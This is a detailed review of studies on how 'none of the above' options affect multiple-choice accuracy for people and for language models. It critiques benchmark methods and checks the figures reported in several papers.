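A test-writer can replace the right answer with NOTA, which makes NOTA the key, or replace a wrong answer with it, which makes it a distractor. Both replacements keep the number of options the same. The test-writer can also add NOTA as an extra option. It is then also a distractor, but the chance level on a four-option question falls from 25% to 20%.

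Adding "none of the above" (NOTA) to the existing options of every question leaves the right answer in place, so NOTA is never correct, and anyone who notices this can ignore that option. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) rejected this method in *WiCkeD* for that reason. They instead replaced a randomly chosen option with NOTA, which makes NOTA correct where it replaced the right answer and wrong elsewhere.

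### Questions that can't take it

Some questions become flawed when NOTA replaces the key. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, give an example from MMLU that asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the key is "fetus". If NOTA replaces "fetus", "embryo" becomes the best answer because an embryo is the stage just before a fetus, but a model that sensibly chooses it gets no credit.

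This is a problem because the question asks for the best answer, not the only correct one. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions*, a guide to writing questions for human exams, also calls NOTA problematic when a question needs judgement and its options aren't absolutely true or false.

It isn't clear how many questions are affected. Tam and colleagues accepted a question only if it had one definite, checkable answer and its options didn't form a natural progression. On average, about 60% of the questions in an MMLU subject passed, from 73% in science and mathematics to 50% in the social sciences. Elhady and colleagues excluded only questions where another option would become correct if the key were removed. They estimated that these make up about 20% of MMLU, roughly half the share that Tam and colleagues' stricter rule excludes.

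### What exam researchers found

Researchers have studied NOTA in human exams for decades without agreeing on whether to recommend it. Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015), in *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests*, describe the guidelines as split and the experimental results as mixed.

The results agree most on difficulty: questions become much harder when NOTA is the correct answer, but the effect is small when it is a distractor. Tam and colleagues report that the average score dropped from 61.4% to 41.8% when NOTA was the correct answer in a 2014 experiment by DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna. In *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?*, Little (2023) replaced one wrong option with NOTA in four experiments. Scores fell from 56% to 53% in one and from 68% to 64% in another, and didn't change in the other two. None of the differences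 was statistically significant.

People often avoid NOTA even when they know the answer. Little describes an experiment by Blendermann, Little and Gray in which people answered more questions correctly when they were given no options than when NOTA was the correct option. NOTA was correct on half of the questions that included it, far more often than in a normal exam, and Little suggests this may be why people avoided it.

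Studies agree less about discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. In 1991, Frary compared questions from 20 college-level tests and found that those with NOTA were slightly harder but discriminated about equally well. In *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, Klapproth tested 128 students and also found that the test was harder with NOTA but that discrimination did not change significantly. Kingston found no significant difference in discrimination for mathematics questions. But other studies reported that discrimination fell when NOTA was the correct answer.

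The theoretical paper *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative* offers an explanation for the conflict. According to its calculations, when a test mixes ordinary and NOTA questions, the ordinary ones discriminate better unless they are in the minority. Researchers usually judge a question by how well it agrees with the total score, which mostly reflects the more common kind of question, so the same question can look better on one test than on another.

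The main objection to making NOTA the correct answer is that test-takers can choose it without knowing the fact being tested. One of Little's questions asks for the currency of Korea and offers the yen, the won, the peso, the renminbi and the rupee. If NOTA replaced the won, someone who knew which countries use the other four could choose NOTA without having heard of the won. NOTA doesn't have this weakness as a distractor, because the test-taker still has to pick out the right answer. *In defence of 'none of the above'* (García-Pérez, 1993) is more favourable to NOTA, and Tam and colleagues cite it as evidence that NOTA may make measurement more accurate when it is a distractor.

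### The first tests on language models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether language models could judge each option independently instead of just comparing the options. They replaced the last option of MMLU questions with NOTA, whether or not that option was the key. Accuracy fell sharply. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose NOTA too rarely, and its stated probabilities became a worse guide to how often it was right. Putting 5 or even 20 worked examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem.

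In this experiment, "none of the above" was correct only when the correct option had been in last place, which would be about a quarter of the time if correct options were evenly spread across positions. Tam and colleagues incorrectly describe the experiment as having replaced the correct option in every question.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in every question, using only questions on which the models' answers were stable. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the other models, none of which chose "none of the above" on more than 48.5% of the questions in any test.

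### Twenty-eight models on MMLU

Tam and colleagues ran the largest comparison of questions where "none of the above" is the correct answer with questions where it is a wrong option. They tested 28 models from 2023 to early 2025, with about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. GPT-4o selected the suitable MMLU questions, and people checked a sample of its decisions. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the prompts included no worked examples.

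| Model | Normal questions | NOTA-as-distractor | NOTA-as-key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.4% | 86.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.1% | 85.5% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 76.0% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.2% | 74.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 61.1% | 31.2% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.8% | 67.4% | 35.0% |

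The average score fell by 6.4 points when NOTA was a distractor and by 38.8 when it was the correct answer. In the second case, only 20 of the 28 models had a drop within the 30–50% range that Tam and colleagues call consistent. Claude 3 Haiku fell by 59.6 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 25.1. The smallest drops, of 16 and 19 points, came from two models that scored below 28% on the normal questions, which limited how far their scores could fall.

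Those two models probably had trouble formatting their answers. They scored 17% and 19% when NOTA was a distractor, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. One of them, a small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length, was limited to 1,024 tokens, so it may often have run out before giving an answer.

In one example, the models had to say which of four molecules are steroids. The right answer was "I and III" (testosterone and progesterone). When that option was missing, GPT-4o chose "I, III and IV", where IV was DNA. When asked about DNA separately, it correctly replied that DNA isn't a steroid. This resembles the behaviour of GPT-3.5, which often solved an arithmetic problem but then failed to choose "something else".

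All of these models are now old, and newer ones can do much better, as GPT-5-mini did when Kim and Jung told it to abstain if no option was correct.

### Subjects, wording and unrelated requests

When NOTA was the correct answer, scores fell least in college mathematics, by 14.6 points, and most in business ethics, by 48.1. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then find that it is not among the options, whereas in business ethics it must compare the options with one another.

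The subjects don't divide so neatly, though. Scores fell by only 15.0 points on "global facts", which mostly tests recall, and fell less in high-school US history (26.3 points) than in elementary mathematics (31.1). The size of the fall also depends on the starting score, since a model that normally gets 40% on a subject can't lose more than 40 points.

The wording of the option also affected scores. GPT-4o-mini got 47.6% with "none of the above", 49.4% with a phrase saying that none of the given options was correct, and 37.6% with "answer not found". An 8-billion-parameter Llama got 32.3%, 25.6% and 13.4%, in the same order. No phrase gave the highest score for every model, so two tests should use the same wording if their scores are to be compared.

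Tam and colleagues also had models sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories or "other", and added 500 remarks unrelated to banking. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly put 96.4% of these remarks under "other", GPT-4o-mini 85.2%, and Gemma 2 27B only 6.2%. Some models that often failed to choose NOTA in an exam could therefore reject every listed option when none was close.

### Do the questions still measure the same thing?

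Tam and colleagues checked the quality of the NOTA questions with two measures from human testing. One of them, the discrimination index, is the share of the top 27% of test-takers who answer a question correctly, minus the same share for the bottom 27%. When NOTA was the correct answer, the average index rose from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and mathematics, and it also rose in the other three subject groups. The top and bottom groups each contain only about eight of the 28 models.

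The other measure, KR-20, is a reliability coefficient. It is high when test-takers who do well on some questions also tend to do well on the rest:

KR-20 = (k/(k − 1)) × (1 − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/σ²)

Here k is the number of questions, pᵢ is the share of test-takers who get question i right, and σ² is the variance of their total scores. KR-20 was very high, between 0.93 and 0.97, in every subject group and version.

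Neither measure shows that the NOTA-as-key questions test knowledge. If some models have a consistently stronger bias toward choosing NOTA than others, those models will do well on all of these questions. The test will then look reliable and separate the models clearly, even if they all know the same amount.

### Mistakes in the published figures

Tam and colleagues' March 2025 preprint gave inconsistent figures for how far scores fell. The fall in business ethics was 48.1% in the summary but 66.3% in the main text, and the fall in college mathematics was 14.6% in the summary but 18% in the main text. The version published that July uses the summary's figures throughout.

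Other errors remain in the published version. The most serious one concerns the selection of questions. Tam and colleagues report that people and GPT-4o agreed on 72.4% of a sample of 200 questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can never be higher than p, so agreement of 72.4% can't produce a kappa of 0.82. If people and GPT-4o each accepted 60% of the questions, they would agree on 52% by chance, and kappa would be only a little over 0.4.

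If the 72.4% is right, a fair number of unsuitable questions probably got through. If half of the disagreements were questions that GPT-4o wrongly accepted, about 23% of the accepted questions would be unsuitable. Even if the models got all of these wrong, their average would fall only from 73.8% to about 57%, still far above the 35.0% they scored. Bad questions could therefore explain a large part of the fall, but probably not all of it.

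It is also unclear whether the selection applied to every result. Tam and colleagues excluded the subject "moral scenarios" as unsuitable for NOTA, yet their chart of subjects shows it falling by 36.7 points.

The position of NOTA is also unclear. Tam and colleagues write that they kept it in the position of the option it replaced, which could be A, B, C or D. Read literally, "none of the above" in position B refers only to A, so it would be true whenever A is wrong, even if the right answer is C. The models could have lost some marks this way when NOTA was a distractor. In the steroid example, however, NOTA is at the end of the list, not in the position of the missing answer.

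### Replacing an option at random

Elhady and colleagues' method, WiCkeD, combines the two versions in one test. For each question, it removes one option at random and puts NOTA at the end of the list. With N options, NOTA is the key with probability 1/N and a distractor otherwise. The method leaves a question unchanged if removing its key would make another option correct.

They tested 18 open models on six benchmarks, with five worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 12.1 points, from about 71% to 59%. The smallest drop was 7.3 points, for a version of Qwen 7B trained to reason, and the largest was 19.7 points, for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. OpenAI's models lost accuracy too, even when they reasoned in writing. Of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, one lost about 4 points and the other about 8, but two of the paper's tables contradict each other on which model lost more.

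A fall of 12 points seems mild next to the 38.8 points that Tam and colleagues measured with NOTA as the key. Most of the difference comes from how often the key is missing. If A_d is a model's accuracy with NOTA as a distractor and A_k is its accuracy with NOTA as the key, its expected accuracy with random replacement is

A = ((N − 1)/N) × A_d + (1/N) × A_k

With Tam and colleagues' averages and four options, this gives 0.75 × 67.4% + 0.25 × 35.0% = 59.3%, which is 14.5 points below the normal score. If 20% of the questions stayed unchanged, as in WiCkeD's version of MMLU, the expected fall would be 11.6 points. In Elhady and colleagues' detailed results, the average fall on MMLU was 11.7 points. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different models and prompts, but their results don't conflict.

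The formula also predicts a smaller fall when there are more options, because NOTA is the correct answer less often. With ten options, the same two accuracies would give 64.2%. Elhady and colleagues found a smaller fall on MMLU-Pro, where the average went from 50.5% to 44.3%. Random replacement can therefore hide a serious weakness, since a model that knows every answer but never chooses NOTA would still score 75% with four options and 90% with ten.

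### Choosing NOTA too often or too rarely

A score based only on questions where NOTA is the correct answer is hard to interpret, because a model that always chooses NOTA gets 100% and one that never does gets 0%, regardless of what either model knows. The table shows what three kinds of guesser would score with four options.

| Guesser | NOTA-as-key | NOTA-as-distractor | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
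| Always chooses NOTA | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Chooses evenly among all four | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Never chooses NOTA | 0% | 33.3% | 25% |

With random replacement, a guesser can't gain by favouring or avoiding NOTA. If it chooses NOTA with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the other three options, it scores q on average when NOTA is correct and (1 − q)/3 when it isn't. Its expected score is therefore 0.75 × (1 − q)/3 + 0.25 × q, which is 25% for any q.

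Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B had the same normal score in Tam and colleagues' test, but Gemma scored 17.9 points higher when NOTA was the correct answer, and Haiku scored 1.5 points higher when it was a distractor. With random replacement, the formula gives 62.2% for Haiku and 65.5% for Gemma, a gap of 3.4 points before rounding. Much of Gemma's 17.9-point lead may therefore come from a greater tendency to choose NOTA.

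To separate willingness from ability, a tester needs to know how often a model chooses NOTA in each version. The hit rate, H, is how often it chooses NOTA when NOTA is correct, which is the same as its accuracy on those questions. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often it chooses NOTA when the right answer is on the list. A model that is merely fond of NOTA will have a high rate of both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, combines them as

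d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. A model that can't tell the two versions apart has a d′ of zero, however often it chooses NOTA.

Even a high d′ doesn't show that a model knows the missing answers. The model may choose "none of the above" because it ruled out every listed option, or because it made a mistake and reached an answer that wasn't listed. The chosen option alone doesn't show which happened. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a study from June 2026, uses a language model to check for "none of the above" answers and tells it to ignore all the reasoning.

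### What training changed

Tam and colleagues tried to remove the weakness through training. They took 4,650 MMLU questions, made a normal version and both NOTA versions of each, and had Llama 3 8B answer every version eight times. They kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers. They then trained one copy of the model to imitate right answers (supervised fine-tuning) and another to prefer right answers to wrong ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The comparison model was trained only on questions without NOTA.

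| Test version | No NOTA in training | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| NOTA-as-distractor | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |
| NOTA-as-key | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| Expected with random replacement | 55.2% | 53.6% | 55.5% |

The last row comes from the formula for random replacement. (The text of the paper gives 52.3% for the supervised model with NOTA as the key, where its table has 49.5%. The 52.3% is that model's average over the two NOTA versions, so it probably came from the wrong row.)

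DPO raised accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when NOTA was the correct answer, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when NOTA was a distractor. Tam and colleagues average the two versions equally and report an improvement from 46.3% to 56.2%. An equal average favors models that choose NOTA more often, since always choosing it would score 50%. If NOTA replaced a randomly chosen option instead, the expected gain would be only about a quarter of a percentage point.

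The trained model gained 29.2 percentage points when NOTA was the key and lost 9.4 when it was a distractor. This is almost exactly the trade-off a guesser would get. A guesser who chooses NOTA 30 percentage points more often gains 30 points when it is the key and loses 10 when it is a distractor. Much of the improvement could therefore come from choosing NOTA more readily on questions where the model was unsure.

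The model may still have become slightly better at noticing a missing answer. Accuracy with NOTA as a distractor sets only an upper limit on false alarms, because the model sometimes picks a different wrong option. If the false-alarm rate was 5% without the NOTA training and DPO raised it to 14.4%, enough to account for the lost accuracy, d′ would rise from 1.08 to 1.26. If DPO raised it to 20%, partly by replacing other errors, d′ would be 1.04 and the model would be no better at telling the two versions apart.

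The same trade-off appeared on GPQA, which wasn't part of the training. DPO raised accuracy from 18.2% to 38.9% when NOTA was the correct answer but lowered it from 39.0% to 30.0% when NOTA was a distractor. If NOTA replaced a randomly chosen option, the expected score would fall from 33.8% to 32.2%.

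## Why models avoid "none of the above"

Training made Llama 3 8B choose "none of the above" more readily, but that result doesn't explain why models avoid it. Not knowing the answer is only part of the reason, since GPT-3.5 often avoided the option "something else" even after solving the problem.

There are at least five possible explanations, and more than one can be true of the same model. They make different predictions.

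| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model picks the least wrong option | It accepts wrong answers when it judges them one at a time, and chooses NOTA more often when the other options are far-fetched |
| It recognises a memorised answer | It loses more accuracy on published questions than on unpublished ones |
| It has learned that NOTA is rarely right | It avoids NOTA even when it can't see the question |
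| Instruction training makes it choose from what is offered | Versions without that training reject bad lists more often |
| The altered question is faulty | The loss shrinks when experts remove questions that have another defensible answer |

### Choosing the least wrong option

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by ranking the options, without judging whether any of them is true. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* tests this idea. The researchers kept only questions that the models got right in every order of the options, then asked a yes-or-no question about each option separately. The table gives the MMLU results, in percent, for prompts without worked examples.

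| Model | Accepts the right answer | Rejects a wrong answer | Chooses NOTA when the right answer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.1 | 73.0 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 65.9 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6 | 68.5 | 23.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7 | 58.8 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2 | 41.7 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.3 | 43.7 | 18.3 |

Llama 3 70B accepted 58% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, although it never chose them in the multiple-choice version. Some of this may come from a habit of answering "yes", like the one Gemma 7B showed on true-or-false questions. Still, the models that rejected more wrong answers generally chose NOTA more often, which fits the explanation. The exception is GPT-3.5, which rejected wrong answers slightly more often than GPT-4o-mini did but chose NOTA only about half as often. Something besides its judgement of the separate options must also have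 contributed to its avoidance of NOTA.

The researchers also returned to questions the models had got wrong and asked them to select every answer that might be correct. On MMLU, GPT-4o's selection included the right answer 90% of the time and its original wrong choice 91% of the time. These similar rates may not mean that the model found the two answers almost equally plausible, because a model that selected every option would score 100% on both measures, and the paper doesn't give the rates for the other options.

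Another test suggests that the right answer often wasn't the models' second choice. When the researchers replaced the tempting wrong answer with meaningless characters, the models chose the right answer on 31% to 58% of the questions. Choosing at random among the three remaining answers would give 33%.

### When the other options are far-fetched

If models settle for the least wrong option, they should readily choose NOTA when every other option is plainly wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev and two models of the same type, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Munot left every correct option off the lists and added NOTA. The other options were either random options from the same dataset or the question's own distractors. The table shows how often each model chose NOTA.

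| Model | HotpotQA, random passages | HotpotQA, own distractors | Legal cases, own distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 84% | 37% |
| Liquid d1 | 100% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 100% | 79% | 17% |

In a separate task, the models had to choose a software tool for a user's request. When given a list of random tools, they chose "none of the above" 93% to 98% of the time.

HotpotQA gives the fairest comparison because the task stayed the same while the passages changed. Models chose NOTA 12 to 21 percentage points less often with the question's own distractors, which tend to cover the same people and events as the right passages. Similar distractors therefore draw models away from NOTA.

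The legal cases are harder to interpret. The model was given the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and had to pick which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state had violated. NOTA was right for the 153 cases in which the state had violated none of them. A model that mistakenly finds a violation in such a case will choose an article even if it has no tendency to avoid NOTA. Violations were also the norm, since 847 of the 1,000 cases in the full set had at least one. Munot didn't try random options on the legal cases, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from similarity and how much from the difficulty of the law.

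Far-fetched options don't rescue every model, either. In Tam and colleagues' banking test, Gemma 2 27B rarely chose "other" even for unrelated remarks.

### Memorised answers

MMLU has been public for years, so a model may have seen its questions in training and recognise the right answer. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) argues that replacing the right answer with "none of the other answers" prevents this. The new option is unrelated to the question in wording or subject, so the model has to rule out the other options.

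This argument has a gap, because a model that could recall the right answer would detect that it was missing from the options and could choose NOTA. Memorisation explains why models avoid NOTA only if they can recognise the right answer when it is shown but can't produce it unaided.

To test the idea, Sánchez Salido and colleagues compared MMLU with UNED-Access 2024, a set of about 1,000 Spanish university entrance questions that nobody had published. They gave both sets to 16 models in English and Spanish, using professional translations, and asked for only the letter of the answer. On average, the models lost 56.9% of their original score on the English MMLU and 49.8% on the Spanish entrance questions. (These are shares of the original score. A fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%.)

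The models lost half their accuracy on the unpublished questions, whose answers they can't have memorised, so this loss is more informative than the one on MMLU. The extra 7 points on MMLU could come from memorisation, but the two exams also differ in their subjects. The researchers excluded only questions whose options already contained a phrase such as "none of the above", so they kept many MMLU questions that Tam and colleagues' stricter rule would have dropped.

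The results for translated questions do not support memorisation as an explanation. According to the paper's abstract, losses are larger in the original language, where a model is more likely to have seen the exact text. But the average losses in the results are slightly larger in translation, at 58.4% for MMLU in Spanish against 56.9% in English, and 50.2% for the entrance questions in English against 49.8% in Spanish.

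Differences between subjects are much larger. The next table shows chance-corrected accuracy on the English version of the entrance questions, first in their normal form and then with NOTA as the correct answer.

| Subject | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98% → 98% | 55% → 40% |
| Biology | 96% → 90% | 96% → 95% |
| Psychology | 85% → 26% | 86% → 68% |
| Literature | 65% → 5% | 82% → 12% |

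OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, lost no accuracy in mathematics, presumably because it could calculate the answer and see that it wasn't listed. But GPT-4o, without writing any reasoning, lost almost none in biology, which involves a lot of factual recall. Relying on memory evidently doesn't always make a model avoid NOTA. In literature both models scored little better than guessing, possibly because many of the questions call for interpretation and leave a reasonable second-best answer on the list.

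### Learning that NOTA is rarely right

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also suggest that models have learned from their training text that "none of the others" is seldom the right answer, which would be a useful rule in an ordinary exam. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant test in *ReMedQA*, although they designed it for another purpose. They gave models medical questions in several forms, including one with NOTA in place of the right answer and one with no options. They then repeated the multiple-choice versions, showing the models only the options.

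| Model | Normal questions | Written answers, no options | NOTA-as-key | NOTA-as-key, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | 64.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | 55.2% | 2.2% |

With the question hidden, a model with no preference would choose NOTA 25% of the time. All three models chose it less often, so they start with a bias against it. This bias may not come from exam statistics, because a model that infers the hidden question from the options would also favour those with medical content.

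The bias also seems to have limited influence when the question is shown. GPT-OSS-120B chose NOTA three times as often as GPT-5-mini when the question was hidden, but their rates were almost equal when it was shown.

These results also confirm that ignorance isn't the main problem. GPT-5-mini wrote the right answer to 85.8% of the questions but chose NOTA on only 64.1%. On at least 21.7% of the questions, then, it could produce the answer unaided and still picked a wrong option when the answer was missing. (Another language model matched the written answers to the original options, which may have made the marking somewhat generous.)

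If models avoid NOTA because they expect it to be wrong, showing them a few examples in which it is right should help. In the "least incorrect" experiments, such examples raised GPT-3.5's score on MMLU from 23.7% to 48.5% and GPT-4o's from 60.3% to 68.6%, but lowered Llama 2 13B's from 17.2% to 6.7%. The gains are consistent with models having learned to expect NOTA to be wrong, but a model could also be copying the examples without judging the options any better.

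The same researchers also tested the models without NOTA on the list. They replaced the right answer with meaningless characters and told the models that they could reply "no answer". GPT-4o did so on 59.5% of the MMLU questions and GPT-4o-mini on 32.8%, compared with scores of 68.6% and 50.6% when NOTA was on the list and the prompt included examples. A bias against the NOTA option can't be the whole explanation, because these models rejected the list even less often when that option wasn't there.

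Training on medical material seems to strengthen the bias. MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, scored 64.6% on normal questions, compared with 55.6% for the original. With NOTA as the key, it scored only 5.9%, compared with 15.0% for the original. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini scored 36.0% with NOTA as the key, and its medical version scored 25.1%. For Llama-3-8B and its medical version, the difference was less than a point. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach a model to assume that a correct answer exists. These scores don't show whether the model learns this as a fact about exams or as part of doing what the user asks.

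### Training to follow instructions

A base language model is trained only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give replies that people like. If this second stage makes models pick an option even when all are wrong, base models should be better than the models trained from them at rejecting a list with no right answer.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, tested this with simple addition problems. A typical prompt contained the problem 0 + 0, offered 1 and 4 as answers without a NOTA option, and told the model to respond solely with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum. The table shows how often four models succeeded without any hint that the answer might be missing.

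| Model | Base version | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 0.0% |

The differences are large, but some of them may reflect how closely models follow instructions rather than how well they judge the options. A base model that ignores the instruction and writes "0" gets full credit, while a model that follows the instruction cannot reject the options. Post-training can evidently remove the problem as well as cause it, since a further round of reinforcement learning raised DeepSeekMath's score from 12% to 100%. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B lost its advantage on MMLU questions.

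A variation on the test gives better evidence that models are following instructions. Góral and colleagues replaced the wrong numbers with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time. Neither noun seems less wrong than the other as an answer to a sum, so these two models were probably just following the instruction to pick A or B.

Telling models that the answer might not be listed helped some of them far more than others. When all the listed sums were wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected them 0.1% of the time without this hint and 99% of the time with it. GPT-4o went only from 0% to 0.9%, although it got every sum right when the correct answer was listed. A test that includes NOTA already gives the model a permitted way to reject the other options, so obedience should matter less there than in these experiments.

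People also sometimes choose an answer when none of the options is right. Góral and colleagues gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right answer. On average, participants answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and noticed 2.02 of the three that had no right answer, while 14 people noticed none. Góral and colleagues conclude that over 80% of the participants struggled, but their own figures rule that out. For the average to reach 2.02, at least 29 of the other 36 people must have noticed all three.

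The researchers suspect that models pick up such habits from the human judgements used in training. They sampled 50 examples from a public collection of those judgements and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect. They didn't test the link by training a model on corrected data.

### Faulty questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced each right answer with "none of the other answers", as described in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A clinician then checked whether the altered questions still offered another defensible answer, and judged "none of the other answers" to be the only correct option in 68 of them.

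Six models answered the 68 questions, writing out their reasoning. PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists them as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. According to Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, DeepSeek got 6 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26.

Those numbers are probably drops in accuracy rather than counts of wrong answers. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a reduction of up to 38%, and 26 out of 68 is 38%. If so, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points, ChatGPT 26 and Llama 38. If the clinician's judgements were sound, faulty questions can't explain these losses, and some models do avoid NOTA when it is clearly right.

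The 32 rejected questions matter just as much, because larger studies usually alter thousands of questions without checking them this way. In *ReMedQA*, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on MedQA fell from 94.4% to 72.4% when NOTA replaced the right answer. If about a third of the altered questions had another defensible answer, they could account for the whole 22-point fall. The true share is uncertain, since a sample of 100 is compatible with roughly 23% to 41%, and a strong model would probably choose NOTA on some of the doubtful questions anyway. GPT-5-mini lost more, 37.5 points, on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, but there is no comparable estimate of how many of those questions are faulty.

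### Hard clinical cases

The *CLEAR* experiments, from May 2026, removed the correct answer and also changed the number of distractors. Guo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Chat. The questions came from MedQA, the Indian entrance exams and the difficult real cases that the medical journal *JAMA* publishes as Clinical Challenges. The open models were given 1,200 questions from each source and the two OpenAI models 400.

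Each question began with the right answer and one distractor. The researchers then added distractors one at a time, up to three (four for MedQA). At every step they also made versions in which "none of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance" replaced the right answer. The models answered both directly and after written reasoning.

Every added distractor lowered accuracy even when the right answer was present. On MedQA, going from one distractor to two lowered accuracy by 14 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model and 7 points for the largest. On the *JAMA* cases, the drops were 14 and 10 points, so the larger model's advantage was smaller there.

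Removing the right answer did far more damage. With three distractors on the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose NOTA about 50% of the time and GPT-4o about 30%. All the Gemma 3 models and three of the four Qwen 2.5 models chose it less than 25% of the time, below the chance level. (The discussion in the paper describes GPT-5.2 as having the lowest rate of all 17 models, which contradicts these results.)

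Adding distractors also reduced the choice of NOTA more than it reduced normal accuracy. For GPT-5.2 on the *JAMA* cases, the drop per distractor was three to four times as large. This is what one would expect if a model chooses NOTA only after rejecting everything else, though Guo and colleagues find it counter-intuitive. Suppose the model has a 79% chance of rejecting each distractor, independently of the others. It will choose NOTA 79% of the time with one distractor, 62% with two and 49% with three. When the right answer is on the list, the model only has to prefer it to the distractors and doesn't have to reject each one outright.

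The wording of the opt-out option made a large difference to how often models chose it. On the *JAMA* cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose NOTA about 50% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Averaged across all models, the rates followed the same order on all three question sets. Guo and colleagues suspect that models are less willing to choose options that give them less authority.

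There are simpler explanations. "I don't know" and "none of these is right" mean different things. A model that has ruled out all three distractors has grounds to choose NOTA rather than "I don't know", and one that wrongly accepts a distractor would choose it rather than ask for help. "I need assistance" must also be even rarer than NOTA as the right answer to an exam question, so a model that had learned how often each option is right would produce the same order.

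Another version offered the models both NOTA and "I don't know". The instructions were to choose NOTA if they could rule out every answer and "I don't know" if they weren't certain. On the *JAMA* cases, the models chose "I don't know" an average of 5% of the time and a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Adding "I don't know" changed GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers by 2 or 3 percentage points when it answered directly, which is too little to mean much with 400 questions.

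The 17 models chose NOTA more often when they wrote out their reasoning, by an average of 8.5 points on the Indian exams, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases, where they did worst.

Guo and colleagues report that the "humility deficit", the difference between a model's normal accuracy and the rate at which it chooses NOTA, grows with model size. Part of this growth is inevitable, because a model that guesses at random scores about 25% on both measures and so has no deficit. A deficit can appear only once the model answers normal questions better than chance.

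The paper attributes the avoidance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between replies guide a model's training. The experiment can't test this, because all 17 models had already gone through instruction training. Faulty questions are another serious possibility. The *JAMA* questions ask "What would you do next?", and if the best next step is missing, the second-best may still be sensible for a doctor to do. The paper doesn't report that a clinician checked the altered questions. GPT-5.2's 50% could therefore reflect poor judgement, reasonable second choices or both.

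### Which explanations survive

Memorised exam answers are the weakest of the five explanations, because models also lost accuracy on unpublished questions. Faulty questions probably inflate most of the published drops in accuracy, and could account for nearly all of the drop for strong models on some medical exams. But they can't explain why GPT-4o accepts two wrong sums, or why models lost accuracy on questions that a clinician had approved.

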